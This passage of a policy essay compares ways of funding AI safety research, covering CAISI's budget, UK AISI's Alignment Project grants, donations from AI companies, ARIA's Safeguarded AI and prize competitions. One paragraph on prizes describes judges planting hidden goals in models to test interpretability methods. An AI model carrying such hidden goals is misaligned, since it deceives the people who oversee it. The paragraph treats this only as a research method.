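Hardly anyone in the debate defends CAISI's present budget. The House Science Committee voted unanimously to establish the centre in law with $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman also favoured a higher figure, and the White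 House's science director told lawmakers the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

If each technical employee costs $400,000 a year, including computing power, CAISI could afford about 25 people on $10 million, 70 on $28 million and 250 on $100 million. A team of 25 could run a few careful tests a year and keep a benchmark up to date, but it could not also develop new red-teaming methods and test every important American and Chinese model. The complaint that government is too small is therefore fair given CAISI's long list of duties, but it would be much weaker if Congress gave the centre one or two measurement jobs and funded them properly.

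### How long the money takes

The American fiscal year starts on 1 October, but Congress did not finish passing the 2026 appropriation until 15 January, after a record-breaking government shutdown. It still had not settled the 2027 budget on 19 November, when Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported that agencies were relying on a continuing resolution due to expire on 11 December. Such a stopgap law normally lets an agency keep spending at the previous year's rate but not start anything new, so CAISI cannot yet count on having $28 million when it hires.

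In June 2026 NIST was already working on its budget request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. If one of its scientists had noticed a new kind of attack on AI agents that month, the first money requested specifically for the problem would have been at least 16 months away. NIST could use existing funds sooner, but the 2026 law makes agencies get approval from the appropriations committees before they move money out of a listed programme. This stops officials from taking money from a programme they dislike, but it also delays changes made for good reasons.

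The NSF's budget is even less predictable. The agency received $8.75 billion for 2026. For 2027, the president requested $3.96 billion, the House committee proposed $7 billion and the Senate committee proposed about $8.83 billion. A university deciding whether to hire someone on NSF money therefore has to prepare for anything from a 55% cut in the agency's budget to a small rise.

Congress rejected most of the president's proposed cuts for 2026, which would have taken between 24% and 57% from the science agencies. However, an appropriation doesn't guarantee that the money will be spent. The Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns against the cuts, describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay or fail to spend what they receive. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House's science adviser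 said in July that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027. The $5 billion is for using AI in science, not for making AI safer.

Much of this delay affects new funding rather than teams already at work. AISI released its Inspect testing software about six months after the institute began. Once a government has hired a team and paid for its computers, the team can change what it tests in a week, as long as the funding continues.

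### What Britain added

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the British government announced another £120 million for AISI to pay for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Parliament usually approves the spending of a government with a majority, so this money is much more certain than the American president's request for CAISI. The £120 million is worth about $160 million, the same as Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. A single foundation can therefore match a government's largest recent commitment to its AI institute, though AISI also has priority access to leading models and can call on other parts of government.

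Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put the Budget's total for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million, most of which isn't for safety research. In October, £415 million of funding was announced for four security programmes (EconoTimes, *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, 2026). Two of them, together worth £130 million, use AI to defend British computer systems, and a third, worth £165 million, is for biosecurity.

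The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) sets out plans for an independent non-profit with enough autonomy to work as fast as a company. The lab will start by using AI to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. Both are worthwhile, but neither would help a DNA supplier recognise a redesigned toxin. The lab's broader mission includes preventing biological threats, so it could take up synthesis screening later if its leaders or the government chose to.

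### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, AISI's largest grant programme to date, is a good test of whether a public body can fund outside researchers quickly. It opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026, new partners had added £12 million and the project had announced its first 60 grants.

More than 800 teams applied, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI checked every application for relevance, feasibility and the strength of the team, among other things, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped these teams improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Almost 60% of the shortlisted teams won a grant, compared with at most 7.5% of all applicants. Because the first stage was short, about 700 unsuccessful teams didn't have to prepare a full proposal.

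AISI took seven months from launch to awards, much longer than the six weeks Coefficient Giving spent on Resolution's grant. But Coefficient Giving was dealing with one organisation, whereas AISI ran an open competition. A small group at an unfashionable university is much more likely to get money from such a competition than through a philanthropist's contacts.

Most of the £27 million went on projects that would be hard to sell. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. In one of UK AISI's examples, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives affect the behaviour of AI systems. In another, the Stanford scientists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a way of training AI whose results follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could predict much better what kind of system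 a training run will produce. In a third, LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language that people can follow. This work will not help auditors in January 2027, but it may still be relevant when the next model appears because it concerns training and incentives in general.

At the average cost per project, funding the 41 shortlisted projects that missed out would have required about £18 million, or about 15% of AISI's new £120 million. This is a rough estimate of how much more research AISI could have funded from teams it had already shortlisted, though reviewers may have had good reasons to reject some of the projects.

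In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) promised to open applications for a second round that summer. By August applications were closed and AISI thought it unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Helping 101 teams with their proposals may have taken too much staff time, and AISI might have wanted to see results before paying for more projects. But a researcher who had turned down another job to prepare an application would have learned of the change too late.

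AISI has also run a smaller Challenge Fund, worth £5 million. According to the UK government, it offers grants of up to £200,000 for open questions in AI security, so it could fund 25 projects at the maximum amount. Several funds with different deadlines give researchers more chances to apply, but they don't make up for the lack of a predictable date. Laboratories can plan more easily around a small competition that is certain to run than around a large one that may not. AISI could offer that certainty fairly cheaply by promising one round a year for five years and letting the amount vary.

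### Money from the companies

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. Without that money, the fund could have paid for roughly 48 average grants instead of 60. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, says in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the hardest problems need independent teams testing different approaches. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the project.

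AISI has accepted money from OpenAI, whose models it tests. The money goes to outside researchers, which makes the conflict of interest less serious than if OpenAI paid the testers' salaries. Most of the research also concerns AI in general and does not evaluate particular products. Even so, an official who wanted another £5.6 million next year would have a reason to soften a damaging report on OpenAI's next model. AISI already depends on developers to let it test models before release, and a donation adds to that dependence.

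A company can also influence which ideas get money. The project's advisory board includes Sydney Levine, a scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would rule out many of the best-qualified people. It would be easier to publish the terms of each donation, bar donors from voting on individual grants, and record which board members stayed out of which decisions. Donors could also commit several years of funding upfront so that they couldn't threaten to withdraw it after an unfavourable report.

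With those protections, taking OpenAI's money looks better than refusing it, because the twelve extra projects are a definite benefit and AISI can limit the risk to its independence. For a fund that paid people to test OpenAI's models, a compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary funding, because the company couldn't threaten to withdraw the money.

The Biosecurity Lab relies much more heavily on companies. The government describes it as having up to £300 million of backing, but *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that two-thirds of this comes from OpenAI and Anthropic as credits and model access rather than cash. OpenAI is giving £100 million in computing and model credits. Anthropic's contribution of up to £100 million also includes technical support.

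Like Thinking Machines Lab's grants, these credits probably cost the donors less than their face value, and the lab cannot use them to pay a biologist or buy a DNA sequencer. Its software could also end up working well only with the donors' models, which would make them hard to replace. But a public laboratory needs access to the best models, and the donors have offered it models they restrict for other users. The lab's first tasks don't involve judging the companies' products. If the government later asks it whether Claude or ChatGPT could help someone make a pathogen, it should already have another source of computing power.

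### Four kinds of programme

Governments can fund this research through an in-house institute, open grants, a directed programme or a prize. These options differ in how fast they move, what researchers can access, how well they can pay and who bears the loss when an idea fails.

| Programme | Speed | Models and computing power | Staff pay | When an idea fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house institute | Slow to set up, then fast | Best access, including to unreleased models | Limited by government rules unless it has special freedom | Staff can move on, but failure may embarrass ministers |
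| Open grants | Months to choose, years to finish | Poor unless the funder supplies them | Mostly university pay | One failure matters little among 60 projects |
| Directed programme | Slow to launch, but its director can change course | The director can buy or negotiate access for every team | More flexible, through contracts | The director can close projects and move the money |
| Prize | Set by the deadline | Entrants usually find their own | Nothing until an entrant wins | The entrants lose their time and money |

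An in-house institute is the best of these at keeping up with new models because its staff can test them before public release. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and credits an unusual structure within government that lets it work like a start-up. CAISI has less freedom, and the House authorisation bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. With that limit in law, more money alone would not make CAISI an American equivalent of AISI. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, but withdrew that amendment too because he wasn't sure what the right number was.

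Grants can support ideas that an institute's managers would not have thought of, and they let a government draw on people who don't want to become civil servants. Their weakness is that recipients may lack the computing power, AI models and expert advice available inside an institute. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing and credits for using AI models as well as money, and one of AISI's alignment researchers can advise each team. This makes its grants more useful than the same sum from an ordinary science agency.

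A directed programme, such as ARIA's Safeguarded AI, falls somewhere between the two. Its original plan was to build AI that came with a mathematical guarantee. People would write a model of part of the world, such as a power grid, and a specification of what must never happen there. An AI system would design a controller for the grid and supply a proof certificate showing that the controller met the specification. A program could quickly check the certificate and reject a bad proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI system. But if the model of the grid left out something important, a valid proof could still give false confidence.

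To carry out this plan, ARIA paid mathematicians to invent languages in which people, and later AI systems, would write the models and specifications. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* described a different emphasis for the £59 million programme, which now aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, including ones that control physical equipment. Its open funding call is for cybersecurity. ARIA may have decided that AI can now do much of the modelling it once expected from people. The mathematics is still useful for this, but the programme now relies on AI systems to do the checking, and those systems need checking too.

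Being able to make a change like this is an advantage when technology moves quickly. A programme director can rewrite a project when a new model makes half of it unnecessary, which a professor with a three-year grant can't easily do. But this freedom also makes the director hard to hold to account. ARIA lists at least 11 of its theory projects as active and at least seven as closed, but doesn't say which of the closed projects finished and which, if any, it stopped early. If ARIA published a short account of why each project closed, other funders could avoid repeating its mistakes, and taxpayers could tell whether it was learning from the evidence or losing interest.

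Prizes are popular with politicians because they cost the government little if nobody wins. The Reliable AI Research Act, which Dorshow wants Congress to pass, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security run prize competitions in interpretability and adversarial robustness. Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it as S. 3336 in December 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee (U.S. Senate, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, 2025). FedScoop describes another bipartisan Senate bill that combines a prize with facilities for testing AI. Britain's October announcement included a £15 million AI challenge prize.

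A prize works only if the judges can recognise a winner. For adversarial robustness, they could attack every entry with the same methods for the same number of hours and reward the one that failed least. This would be fair, but the winner might still be vulnerable to other attacks. Interpretability is harder to judge because nobody knows what goes on inside a large model well enough to check the entrants' answers. The judges could plant hidden goals in several models and see which entrants found them, much as Anthropic's researchers did in 2025. However, the prize could then go to a method that finds planted goals but misses ones that arise naturally.

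A prize's rules also affect who enters. Few university teams can afford to buy a year's computing power for a small chance of winning, but OpenAI and Google can. A government could give promising entrants computing credits and a modest grant before the final. It would then be paying for some entries that fail, which would remove much of a prize's appeal to politicians.

### Matching the programme to the problem

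Measurement problems need a permanent team and a budget that renews every year, because the work is never finished. Examples include collecting recent deepfakes, checking how many watermarks survive cropping and calibrating red teams against an older model. The results also have to come from someone the companies don't pay. An institute such as AISI or NIST is the natural choice. A prize would work poorly, because somebody has to keep updating the test after the prize is awarded.

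Such a team need not be large, but it needs protection from sudden budget changes. Congress already set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI work in 2026. It could set a similar minimum for each important test, including one for deepfake detectors, so that NIST could not drop the test to fund more fashionable work. The House Science Committee has approved a bill directing NIST to support research and standards on the origin of digital content, and that bill would be a suitable place to set these minimums.

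An unsolved scientific problem needs many attempts, most of which will fail. Nobody knows how to predict what an entirely unfamiliar protein does, or how to prove that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use. Open grants suit the early stage, when the best idea might come from economics or mathematics. Once a few approaches look promising and depend on one another, a directed programme can make the teams use the same data and drop the approaches that fail. Continuity matters more than speed for this kind of research. A programme that takes seven months to choose its projects and then supports them for five years will probably achieve more than one that chooses in six weeks and stops after a year.

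Access to models also matters for this kind of work, and governments increasingly have to provide it. The 2026 appropriation included $30 million for a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers and students computing power and data. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 to make it permanent. Obernolte, who also sponsored that bill, worries that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only behind closed doors at large companies. The $30 million is three times CAISI's share of the same appropriation, but it has to support many kinds of AI research besides safety.

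If a tool works and nobody uses it, more research is usually the wrong remedy. DNA screening for well-known pathogens, for example, needed a rule requiring it. A government can also create demand by buying the tool itself. A prize is useful when a product is nearly ready but its maker is not well known, because winning brings publicity and perhaps a first customer. A prize won't persuade a DNA supplier to pay for reviewing orders if competitors don't have to.
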